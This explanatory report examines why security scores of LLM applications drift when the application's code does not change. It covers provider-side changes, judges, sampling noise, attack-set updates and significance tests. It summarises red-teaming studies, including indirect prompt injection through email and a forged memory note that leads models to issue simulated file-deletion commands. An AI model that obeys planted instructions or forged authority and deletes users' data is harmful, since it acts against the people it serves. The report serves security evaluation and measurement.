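# Score drift in security evaluations of AI applications: why a robustness rating changes when the application's code does not

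## What a security score measures and what can change beneath an application

Score drift is a change over time in the security score of an AI application whose own code has stayed the same. It occurs in applications built on large language models, which write text in response to text. Before launch, a testing team attacks the application under controlled conditions and sums up its resistance in one number, called a security score or robustness rating. Many companies that build such applications pay a provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, to run the model and give them access to it over the internet. The provider therefore controls much of what the team tested and can change it later, so the score does not describe the application alone.

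F5 (2026), a network-security company that sells AI security tests, wrote that a model scoring around 93 in one round of testing can score 73 to 77 a couple of months later with no change to the customer's code, "simply because the underlying model shifted". F5 made this claim in a marketing post, without naming the model or giving the number of test runs. The claim may still be right, but checking it requires knowing what goes into a score.

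### One request and who controls it

A shop might have a customer-service assistant that reads incoming emails, looks up orders and writes replies. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's code fetches the order record and combines the record, the email and the shop's instructions to the model into one block of text. It sends this text, a model name and perhaps some settings to an endpoint, the named network address through which an application calls a provider's model. The shop controls everything up to this point except the email, in which the sender can write anything.

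From here on, the provider controls how the request is handled. A router matches the model name to a version of the model and picks machines to run it. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated version that the provider offers as fixed, or it may be an alias, which the provider may point at a newer version at any time. Some newer names have no date but still refer to a single fixed version, so an undated name isn't necessarily an alias. The provider may add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shop never sees. A safety filter checks the incoming text and may block it.

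The text then reaches the weights, the numbers produced by training, which are used to calculate probabilities for the next fragment of text. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the reply and repeats the process. Decoding settings control how it picks. The best known is temperature, which sets how often the software picks less likely fragments. A second filter may check the finished reply. The reply then returns to the shop's code, which sends it to the customer or acts on it, such as by starting a refund.

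The shop used to have some control over decoding because a request could set its own temperature, but model providers are phasing this out. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones for its Gemini models in July 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, accepts no custom temperature. For supported agent work with that model, OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that can stop a conversation for review.

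The served configuration is everything involved in answering a request at a given moment: weights, the provider's system prompt, safety filters, routing, decoding settings, software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model name does not identify any one such configuration. The provider uses the name to route a request and can change each layer behind it without changing the name. Two callers using the same name on the same day may also reach different configurations, because providers roll out changes in stages and may serve regions or accounts differently. In ordinary software, a security finding refers to a numbered version or to a hash, a short code computed from the file, so anyone can check later whether they have that file, but the shop has no such check for the model it calls.

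### From attacks to a score

Two kinds of attack matter for the shop. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content the model reads and meant to override those of the application or its user. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the categories overlap, since an injection may be used to jailbreak the model. It may also be used to steal data or misuse a tool. They call an injection indirect when it arrives in outside material such as a web page or an email.

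The shop's assistant reads email from strangers, so indirect injection is the obvious worry. F5 Labs (2026), F5's research arm, described a flaw in an OpenAI research agent that let hidden instructions in an email extract data from the user's mailbox. OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025. A repair like that by the provider would raise a customer's score without any work by the customer, so scores can drift up as well as down.

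Suppose the testing team writes 200 attacks and sends each one through the assistant once. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. Here, an attack succeeds if the assistant discloses another customer's details, starts a refund nobody authorised or writes something the shop has forbidden. If ten attacks succeed, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated rule, is 10/200, or 5%. The simplest security score is 100 minus that percentage, so the shop gets 95, and each further success would lower the score by half a point.

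A score depends heavily on the stated rule for counting successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often count different things under one label. Some testers try each attack once, while others try it many times and record a success if any try works. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds 1% of the time under the first rule, but with 392 tries the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 chances per request and its rival scored 31% with a single chance. If the shop's team had switched from one rule to the other between two tests, its score could have dropped sharply with nothing else changed.

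The score also depends on whether the team tests the bare model or the application with its safety filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen et al., 2025) found that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique tested, so a test of the bare model can overstate how often attacks succeed against the deployed application.

Commercial scores are more elaborate than the shop's. F5's Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) also runs from 0 to 100, but it weighs attacks by their severity and by the least effort needed to break the model. On the shop's scale, a fall from 93 to 75 would mean that 50 of 200 attacks succeeded, up from 14. A CASI fall of the same size can't be converted into a number of successful attacks.

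### What the score depends on

The shop's score can be written as

S = f(application, served configuration, attack set, judge, chance)

where the judge term includes the rule for counting successes. Chance is on the list because decoding usually involves a random draw, so the same email may get past the assistant on one run and fail on the next. Judges make errors too, and these can shift a score on their own.

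The definition of score drift holds the first term fixed and lets the other four change. The first term can still vary, though, because the shop's order database and help pages change daily without anyone touching the code, and a test that uses live data will pick up those changes. In the newsletter essay *Version Drift*, tairc calls this pipeline drift and distinguishes it from changes in the model, in its configuration and in the evaluation. The shop can control for pipeline drift by testing against a frozen copy of its data, but it cannot freeze the served configuration.

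It would be convenient if each term contributed its own number of points and the points added up. There is no reason to expect that. Suppose that between March and September the provider replaces a filter, and the testing team also updates its attacks. The new filter handles the old attacks almost as well as its predecessor did, but it misses a style of wording that is common in the new set. With invented numbers, the four possible tests might come out like this:

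| | Old attack set | New attack set |
|---|---|---|
| March configuration | 95 | 93 |
| September configuration | 92 | 80 |

The shop's score falls 15 points, from 95 in March to 80 in September. Changing only the configuration lowers it by 3 points, and changing only the attacks lowers it by 2. The other 10 points are lost only when both change. So the provider's contribution is 3 points if the team measures it with the old attacks and 13 if it uses the new ones, and both figures are correct. A team can find a cause by changing one term at a time and reporting what the others were. For the shop, that means running the old attacks with the old judge against today's endpoint several times. Running the new attacks against the March configuration would be just as informative, but the provider may no longer serve it.

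Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests against two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, collecting 49 replies to each request under each setting. The success rate per reply stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperature had lowered the odds of success for many requests but raised others slightly above zero, and a small chance per reply becomes a large chance of at least one success in 49 replies. A provider that raised its default temperature could therefore leave the robustness score unchanged for a tester who counts single replies and lower it for one who counts any success over many replies.

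### How the served configuration changes

The most visible change occurs when a provider points an alias at a new model version. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. It promises two weeks' notice by email before such a switch. OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, and recommends other models for production use. If the shop's assistant had called `chat-latest` since early June, it would have run on four different models by the second week of October, with no change to its code.

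A team that avoids aliases can still be forced to change models when the provider retires a version. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` on 8 October. The same day, it redirected `gemini-3.5-flash` to version 3.6, although its documentation had used that name as the example of a stable one.

OpenAI handles retirement differently. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` as its replacement. Requests for the old name will then fail, so someone at the shop has to edit it. Strictly speaking, that one-line edit changes the application, so any resulting change in its score is no longer drift. But the shop did not choose the edit and changed nothing else, so it seems sensible to attribute the effect to the provider.

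Filters and system prompts can change while the model version stays the same. The US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over a jailbreak and lifted the suspension 18 days later. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that detects requests for software vulnerabilities or attack code and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8. Customers still requested the model by the same name. A security test with many such requests would now partly test Opus 4.8, while a test made up of refund scams might show no difference.

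The least visible changes are in serving software and hardware. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in the way the models encoded images, without changing either model's name. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, which would include the shop if its customers attach photographs of damaged goods. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model ID never change, but the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them can. Anthropic tells customers who notice a difference on a previously stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

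### The provider's share

These causes are hard to tell apart in F5's monthly scores. *The authority trap* (2026), F5's summary of several months of testing, reports that one model lost more than 29 CASI points in a month and another's score changed by more than 55 over the whole period. It notes that providers can update system prompts and classifiers without changing a model's name. But F5 also changes its test. It has said that its attack library grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, and F5 Labs added a new attack to its suite in February 2026 and another in July.

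Between June and July, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.62 to 89.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 93.63 to 92.54. Anthropic commits to fixed weights for both, so the attack added in July is at least as plausible an explanation as a change in the model. It is harder to judge whether one added attack could also explain a fall of 29 points. That seems unlikely, but CASI depends partly on which successful attack needs the fewest resources, so a single attack that needs very few could in principle lower the score a lot.

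In the same summary, F5 gives Qwen3.5-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, a CASI score of 80 in one paragraph and 58 in another, without explanation. The scores may come from different months or set-ups, or one may be an error. Hidden retraining by a provider is unlikely to explain the gap, because the weights are public.

A change in the underlying model is thus one of four possible explanations for a fall from 93 to the mid-70s. Whether a certificate still applies depends on how much of the change in score the provider causes. If most of it comes from chance, judges and new attacks, the shop's 95 still describes the system that answers its customers, measured against an older test. If most of it comes from the provider, the 95 may describe a served configuration that no longer exists and that the shop cannot retest.

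## How far a score moves when nothing has changed

Suppose the shop's testing team runs its 200 attacks against the assistant in the morning and again in the afternoon, and nobody changes the code, the served configuration, the attacks or the judge in between. The two scores will probably still differ a little. Anyone who blames the provider for a drop in the score has to show that the drop is larger than this difference, and that it didn't come from a new judge or new attacks.

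### Chance

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used no jailbreak wording. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the software's random draws). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

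With a larger Llama model as judge, 32% of the requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B received more than one label across the 20 replies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same replies, the figure was 27.3%, and for the other three models it ranged from 18.4% to 27.7%. Some of this instability comes from the middle label, which is for partial answers. When Larsen counted these as refusals, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

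Some of it also comes from mixing temperatures, which a team retesting the shop's assistant would not do. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, 23.6% of requests to the Llama model changed label across the five seeds, compared with 5.1% at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely fragment. Labels probably still change at temperature 0 because chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on which requests they process together, and this can tip the choice between two almost equally likely fragments. At temperature 0, the Llama model gave five identical replies to 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

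A flip rate of 32% does not mean that a score moves by 32 points. Some requests flip towards compliance while others flip back, and most of this cancels out. If attack *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ on any one try, the variance of the attack success rate between two runs of the same *n* attacks is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

An attack that always or never works adds nothing to this sum, so all the noise comes from attacks that work only some of the time. Suppose five of the shop's 200 attacks always succeed, 185 never do and ten succeed half the time. The score will average 95 with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If every attack had a 5% chance instead, the standard deviation would be 1.5 points, the largest possible when attacks succeed independently and at that average rate.

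A test with many borderline requests will therefore give a noisier score than a test of the same size made up of clear-cut ones. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

A team can also measure the noise directly by asking an unchanged model the same questions twice and comparing the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan ran it on 40 model set-ups, using 180 questions about whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needed. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Readings of one unmodified model on different server instances also varied by up to about 3 points. For the shop, a null test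 would mean running the whole attack set twice on the day of certification and publishing both scores.

### Testing a five-point fall

In March, ten of the shop's 200 attacks succeeded, for a score of 95. Suppose that in September 20 succeed, so the score is 90. The simplest test treats the two rounds as independent random samples and divides the difference in success rates by its standard error:

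z = (0.10 − 0.05) / √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925 / 200) ≈ 1.9

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the team could not claim a change, even though twice as many attacks got through.

If the team used the same attacks both times, it can do better by comparing each attack's two results. Suppose eight attacks succeeded in both rounds, 12 only in September and two only in March. Attacks with the same result in both rounds don't show the direction of a change, so the test leaves them out. If nothing had changed, each of the 14 attacks that switched would have been equally likely to switch either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses is (1 + 14 + 91)/2¹⁴, and doubling it to allow for either direction gives p ≈ 0.013. With this test, the same five-point fall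 is fairly strong evidence of a change.

The p-value depends on the total number of switches as well as the difference between the two kinds. If 18 attacks had newly succeeded and eight had newly failed, the score would also have fallen by five points, but p would be about 0.08. A team can only run this test if it has kept the result of every attack, so a certificate that gives only a score is not enough. Testing more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that tests every month and reacts whenever p is below 0.05 has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

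Small tests also miss real changes. With 200 fresh attacks per round, the team would detect a true rise from 5% to 10% slightly less than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, it needs about 430 attacks per round. If it reuses the same attacks in both rounds, it needs only about 220, provided their outcomes switch in the same proportions as in the example. Kaplan's study included a set of 35 HarmBench requests, for which the smallest reliably detectable change was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison.

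All these figures are based on treating each attack as separate evidence, but testers often write one template and generate variants of it. The shop's 200 attacks might be 40 templates with five variants each. One template might be a fake notice from head office approving a refund, with only the names and amounts changing between variants. If the assistant starts acting on such notices, all five variants may succeed together, even though the team has found only one weakness.

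The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The 200 attacks are then equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and z in the first test falls from 1.9 to 1.1. An increase this large is realistic, since Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that the correlation among them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

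Suppose ten of the 12 new successes in the paired test came from two templates. The model still made a separate random draw for each variant, so p ≈ 0.013 is still evidence that something has changed. But it is weak evidence that the assistant has become worse at resisting attacks in general, because nearly all of it comes from those two templates. Buyers usually read a security score as a claim about attacks in general.

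Rare failures are much harder to track, so the better an assistant's defences are, the larger the test needed to detect that its failures have doubled. Kaplan calculates that telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and more if the questions are paraphrases of one another. With 200 independent attacks, the shop would have a 45% chance of scoring a perfect 100 at the lower rate and a 16% chance at the higher one. A perfect score on 200 attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 1.5%.

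### When the judge changes

These calculations assume that the judge is the same in both rounds, but judging whether an attack worked can be difficult. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, describes an injection that failed on the first try and worked when repeated. Selvi also warns that some apparent successes are not real, since a model asked to reveal its secret instructions may invent some. Selvi advises repeating attacks and then verifying any that seem to work.

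*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a widely used open-source tool that automatically attacks a model and reports how often the attacks succeed. Most of Garak's built-in judges are fixed rules, such as a search for typical refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models at temperature 0 and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply twice, with Garak's default judge for the category and with the model Grok 4.1.

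In 22 of the 25 categories, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies, and in six they disagreed on more than half. In the Misleading category, they disagreed on 97%. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed with the default judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 replies, though that human was the study's first author.

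The proposed remedy is to replace the default judge only where a model is more accurate. Replacing 17 judges raised accuracy to 89.9%, while replacing all 22 gave 89.3%, because the fixed rules were more accurate in four categories. Cost is a minor obstacle, since using Grok throughout added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. This figure is closer to a worst case than to an observed shift, because they set the width of each range by how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. A success rate would move that far only if every disagreement went in the same direction.

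Larsen's data make it possible to calculate an actual shift. Both of Larsen's judges labelled the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Turning their labels into scores out of 100 gives:

| What counts as a successful attack | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| Full or partial compliance | 87.0 | 80.4 |

The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies, but switching from one to the other still lowers the score by 2.7 or 6.6 points, depending on the counting rule. Changing both the judge and the rule lowers it by 14 points, even though the replies are the same.

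A judge that stays the same distorts scores much less. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models being tested. Kaplan also notes that a judge's errors largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison, provided the judge makes the same errors both times. Suppose the shop's judge misses one in ten successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones. A true rise in the attack success rate from 5% to 10% would be measured as a rise from 6.4% to 10.8%, which is 4.4 points instead of 5.

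A team that calls a hosted judge model through an alias may get a different model in September without knowing it. Even a fixed judge can label identical replies differently. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to a request at temperature 0, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled them inconsistently in nine of those cases. A team can check for both problems by storing the March replies and having the September judge score them again. If the stored replies now score 92 instead of 95, the judge accounts for the three-point drop.

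### Pass marks and repeated attempts

Small changes in a score can have large consequences when a certificate depends on a pass mark. Suppose the shop needs a score of at least 90, which allows up to 20 successful attacks in 200, and each round uses fresh attacks. An assistant would pass about 88% of the time if the true attack success rate were 8%, but only about 23% of the time if it were 12%.

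An assistant close to the pass mark can also get a different verdict without changing. If the true success rate of attacks on it were exactly 10%, it would pass about 56% of the time, and two rounds of testing would give opposite verdicts about half the time. A range would be more informative than a verdict. For ten successful attacks in 200, the 95% interval for the score is about 91 to 97.

Repeated attempts can also magnify small changes. Anyone can email the shop 50 times. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 50 works is about 39%, and it rises to about 64% if each has a 2% chance. A team that tries each attack once would see its score drop from 99 to 98, which it could not tell from noise. With 50 tries per attack, the score would fall from 61 to 36.

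This calculation assumes that every attack has the same small chance of working on every try. If the 1% came from two attacks in 200 that always work, it would still be 1% after 50 tries. Real attack sets fall between these two cases. In Larsen's study, the model complied fully at least once in 454 pairings of a model and a request. The median number of tries expected before the first success was two, and 69% of the pairings needed five or fewer. This suggests that many of the successes came from requests that work often. But 20 replies per request will rarely reveal a request that works once in several hundred tries, and repetition raises the success rate of such requests the most.

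### New attacks on an old model

F5 changes the attacks between editions of its public leaderboard, often every month. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), an archive going back to February 2025, names a new attack technique in each edition from June to October 2025. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) records another, BiasJailbreak, in May 2026. These changes can have a large effect on scores. CalypsoAI created the index and was later bought by F5. In August 2025, it had AI agents write an entire pack of 10,000 attack prompts for the first time, and average scores across all tested models fell by 12.5%. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights, fell from 66.13 to 59.34.

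The archive also contains larger unexplained jumps. Between February and March 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 72.76 to 18.73. GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models lost between 43 and 49 points in the same month. A change in the attacks or the scoring formula is a much more likely cause than OpenAI and Google both weakening old models this drastically within the same few weeks.

Something similar seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. Four models made the top ten in every edition from May to August:

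| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |

The scores of all four models, which come from three companies, fell in June and had recovered by August, three of them to within a point of where they started. Anthropic commits to fixed weights for Haiku 4.5, and anyone can download the weights of the Qwen model. In June, F5 Labs (2026) added an attack called Topic Bridge, which inserts a made-up conversation that drifts step by step from a harmless subject to the attacker's instruction. This could explain the fall but not the recovery, which the August notes in F5 Labs (2026) don't explain either. F5 may have dropped some attacks or changed how much they count toward the score.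 The table covers only models that stayed in the top ten, so it leaves out any that fell and did not recover.

F5 claims that a change in the underlying model can take a score from around 93 to the mid-70s. In the June edition, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.5-122B each fell by about that much. Qwen3.5-122B went from 91.03 to 73.31. Two of the three models have public weights. F5 may have reached them through a hosting company that changed its software or filters, which could also have lowered the scores. But if these are the cases F5 had in mind, a change in the test is a better explanation than a change in the models.

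The shop's team could check for this by also testing a second model that it runs on its own machines and never updates. If that model's score falls too, the test has probably changed. But the team could not simply subtract that model's fall from the assistant's, because new attacks lower some models' scores more than others'. In June, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 4.7 points and Qwen3.5-122B lost 17.7.

A score that stays the same can mislead as well. F5's second index, the Agentic Resistance Score, measures resistance to longer attacks by AI agents. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 on it in 12 consecutive monthly editions, from July 2025 to June 2026. Repeated tests of a model whose answers vary randomly would hardly ever agree to two decimal places, so F5 probably tested Phi-4 once and carried the result forward. The main index has a similar problem, as its archived top tens for February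 and April 2026 have the same ten scores. Anyone comparing those two tables would find no drift, whatever the providers had done in between.

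## Repeated attacks on model endpoints whose names stayed the same

The most direct way to look for drift caused by a provider is to repeatedly send the same attacks to the same model name and count how many succeed each time. A single round of tests, however large, cannot show a change. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu et al., 2025) compared jailbreaks on nine models using 160 forbidden questions and tested eight defences. It found that the attacks it calls heuristic-based can succeed often but are easy for defences to stop.

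A provider could add a defence against certain attacks without changing the model's name. Those attacks might then become much less effective while others worked as well as before, and a tester would have to repeat the whole set to notice.

### A forged note in an assistant's memory

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports measurements from several dates, mostly between January and August 2026, with some in October. In the main task, the model is an assistant that manages files and has a tool for deleting them. Its memory holds one note telling it to preserve the files and another, forged by the attacker, that claims the authority to have them deleted. The system prompt tells the model to consult its memory and does not forbid deletion. The attack succeeds if the model issues a deletion command in the format that the surrounding software would execute,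 although the software only simulates the deletion.

This task avoids most of the problems with judges because a program can check whether the command is there. But Leong reached the hosted models through an institutional gateway, which passes requests on to providers. The gateway returns a model name with each reply, but Leong could not confirm which version had produced the reply and did not test whether the gateway forwarded the system prompt and tool descriptions unchanged. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the gateway rather than the provider.

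In the October version of the paper, Leong withdrew several of the first version's main claims, including the claim that a model had recognised forged notes and followed them anyway. Leong also corrected the evidence on change over time. A June figure for GPT-4.1-mini came from 150 tries in a single test condition, not from 691 tries as first stated. Leong has not released the logs or code, and no other researcher has replicated the results.

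Some of the largest changes appear within a separate series of tests in which an instruction in the system prompt conflicts with a rule stored in memory. Leong compared the first and second halves of the series and found that the rate of conflicting tool calls differed by more than 10 percentage points for 11 of 21 models. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 27.4% to 81.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 38.9% to 4.5%.

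However, the two halves may have contained different mixes of test conditions. Suppose a model makes the conflicting call in 80% of tries under one condition and 5% under another. If 30% of the tries in one half and all of the tries in the other were under the first condition, the rates would be 27.5% and 80%, with no change in the model. Leong could not tell whether the cause was the mix of conditions, the routing of requests or a change by the provider.

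### Two backends behind one name

OpenAI's replies can carry a fingerprint, a short code meant to identify the backend configuration that produced them. If the codes are reliable, a tester can use them to compare backends that serve the same model name in the same period. Leong's raw figures for GPT-4.1-nano in August 2026 were 33.4% under one fingerprint, 36.7% under a second and 80.5% under a third. These gaps mostly reflect differences between the 11 test conditions, because none of the conditions ran under more than one fingerprint.

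GPT-4.1 provides a much better comparison. In one cell of another experiment, it received the same attack 200 times under the same system prompt, and its responses carried two different backend fingerprints. The model issued the deletion command in 16 of 74 tries (21.6%) under one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 (0.8%) under the other. If the two backends had been equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about once in two million experiments.

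That calculation treats every try as independent, although all 200 used the same attack. It also ignores the other comparisons Leong could have made in the data. If only a third of the tries counted as independent, the result would be roughly 5 of 25 against 0 of 42, which still gives p ≈ 0.006. Adjusting the original p-value for 1,000 comparisons would leave it below 0.001. The result remains significant under either of these corrections alone, but not under both together. The cell is still the study's strongest evidence that one model name can refer to backends with different levels of resistance.

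The difference between the backends may be small. Leong generally ran models of this type at temperature 0, but rounding differences between chips can still change the output when two options are almost equally likely, and so could determine whether the model issued the deletion command. The backends could also have run different weights or filters.

The combined success rate in this cell was 17 in 200, or 8.5%, which describes neither backend. It depends on how the gateway or the provider divided the requests. If a share *w* of requests goes to the weaker backend, the expected rate is

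21.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) percent

The attack would succeed 2.9% of the time if 10% of requests went to the weaker backend, and 19.5% of the time if 90% did. A provider could therefore change a customer's score by rebalancing traffic, without altering either backend. If a team runs all its tests in one afternoon, its score may mostly reflect how requests were routed that afternoon.

### Changes over weeks and months

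The changes between measurement windows are larger and harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 issued the deletion command in 100% of tries in July 2026 and in none of 150 on 19 August. GPT-5.2 issued it in 0% of tries in July, 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% on 16 August. Leong warns that such comparisons involve different scripts, prompt wordings or campaigns, so they cannot isolate the effect of time. For GPT-5.4, both the script and the wording had changed.

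Later results make a lasting change in GPT-5.4 unlikely. On 5 and 7 October, under two other scripts, it issued the command in every valid attempt when it wasn't also told to look for forgeries. The zero result in August may have come from the script used that day or from a temporary change in the served configuration.

Scripts can easily have effects this large. On 5 October, GPT-5.5 issued the deletion command in 28 of 150 tries. Two days later, with a different forged note placed elsewhere in the conversation, it did so in all 150. For GPT-4.1-mini, one August campaign recorded no conflicting calls in 2,414 tries, while a test with another protocol on 14 August recorded deletions in about 98%. Someone who knew only the dates and the model name might have reported a large change in security within the month.

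Repeats on the same day were much steadier. On 14 August, three sessions with GPT-4.1-mini gave 148 deletions in 150 tries, 146 in 150 and 92 in 93. The third session lost 57 tries to technical errors, and a fourth lost all 150. But a success rate near 98% has little room to vary, since chance gives a standard deviation of about one percentage point in 150 tries. The attack worked less often on GPT-5.2, and the results varied more. The 9.3% on 16 August represents 14 deletions in 150 tries, and an earlier run that day produced only two. If the tries were independent, chance would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time.

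A broader check of eight models on 5 and 6 October found little change between the two days in most tests. Leong compared 80 combinations of model, prompt set and message layout, and the 95% interval for the difference in rates between the days excluded zero in only one. Chance would produce about four such results if every rate could vary, but many were at or near zero on both days.

The paper's closest thing to a controlled retest over a longer period is Leong's repeat of a July experiment. On 7 October, Leong reran the original script on the same ten model names, with the same system prompt, forged note, tool description and output limits. One version of the test also told the model to look for forged claims before acting. The table gives the share of tries in which the model issued the deletion command, for the cells that were neither 0% nor 100% on both dates.

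| Model | Told to look for forgeries? | July | 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 16.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 67.3% | 0% |
| o3 | Yes | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 84.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The GPT-5.5 result is weak because 95 of its 150 tries in July ended in technical errors. The falls for GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are harder to dismiss. The script was the same, and each fall exceeds 15 points, far more than chance would normally produce in about 150 independent tries. All three models became more resistant, so a customer's score on this test would have risen.

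This comparison still can't show that the providers changed the models. Requests may have reached different backends on the two dates, and the gateway could have changed. Leong also could not recompute all the July figures from the original records. Two dates are too few to distinguish a lasting shift from the kind of variation that GPT-5.2 showed within a day.

It also tests only one attack, whereas a security score averages over many. Suppose the success probability of each of 200 attacks rose or fell by 20 points between two dates, independently of the others. The average success rate would typically move by only 20/√200, or about 1.4 points. For a score to fall from 93 to 75, most of the affected attacks would have to move in the same direction. A new version or a weaker filter could cause that, but small numerical differences between backends probably would not.

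GPT-5.1 may be an example of such a broad change. In early August it issued the deletion command in 77% of tries across 50 differently worded attacks. In mid-August Leong recorded 0% in 500 tries, also across 50 wordings. However, Leong used a narrower definition of the target for the 0% figure, counting commands aimed at the protected folder or something inside it but not commands to delete its parent folder. When Leong included the parent-folder commands, the mid-August rate was 30.4%, so some of the apparent fall may come from the scoring rule.

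Technical errors can produce false improvements too. In another of Leong's experiments, the GPT-5.5 endpoint rejected all 500 requests because they set a temperature it did not accept, and the script counted each rejection as a case where the model deleted nothing. When Leong fixed the script and reran the test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 500 attacks, so the original result of zero deletions happened to be correct. If a customer's old test script sends a setting that the provider has since withdrawn, the customer could get a perfect score in the same way, even though no attack reached the model.

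### The missing test of a whole application

All these tests attack a model through a simple test program. A deployed application has its own instructions, data and filters, and may also have checks outside the model, such as a refund limit in a shop's code. Those checks could stop an attack that had begun to work on the model, so a change in the endpoint may not change the application's score. The change could also affect the application more than the endpoint tests indicate, if the application relies on behaviour that they don't cover.

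A limited search of research papers found no study that retested a whole deployed application on a fixed schedule with the same attacks and judge. The search did not cover company reports or news, so such a test may exist. It would be the most direct way to measure how much a score like the shop's changes because of the provider. Natanzi and Tang list safety regression testing (checking whether an update has made a system less safe) among the field's open problems. They argue that developers should treat every model update as a security event, especially when the application can use tools or read private data.

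*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) shows what one round of such a study could look like. The researchers attacked real applications through their interfaces, ran each attack prompt five times and checked every result by hand. They also responsibly reported the successful attacks to the developers, but this makes the applications poor subjects for a later drift study, because a developer who fixes a reported weakness changes the application. A company testing its own product can avoid this problem by keeping an unrepaired copy in an isolated environment.

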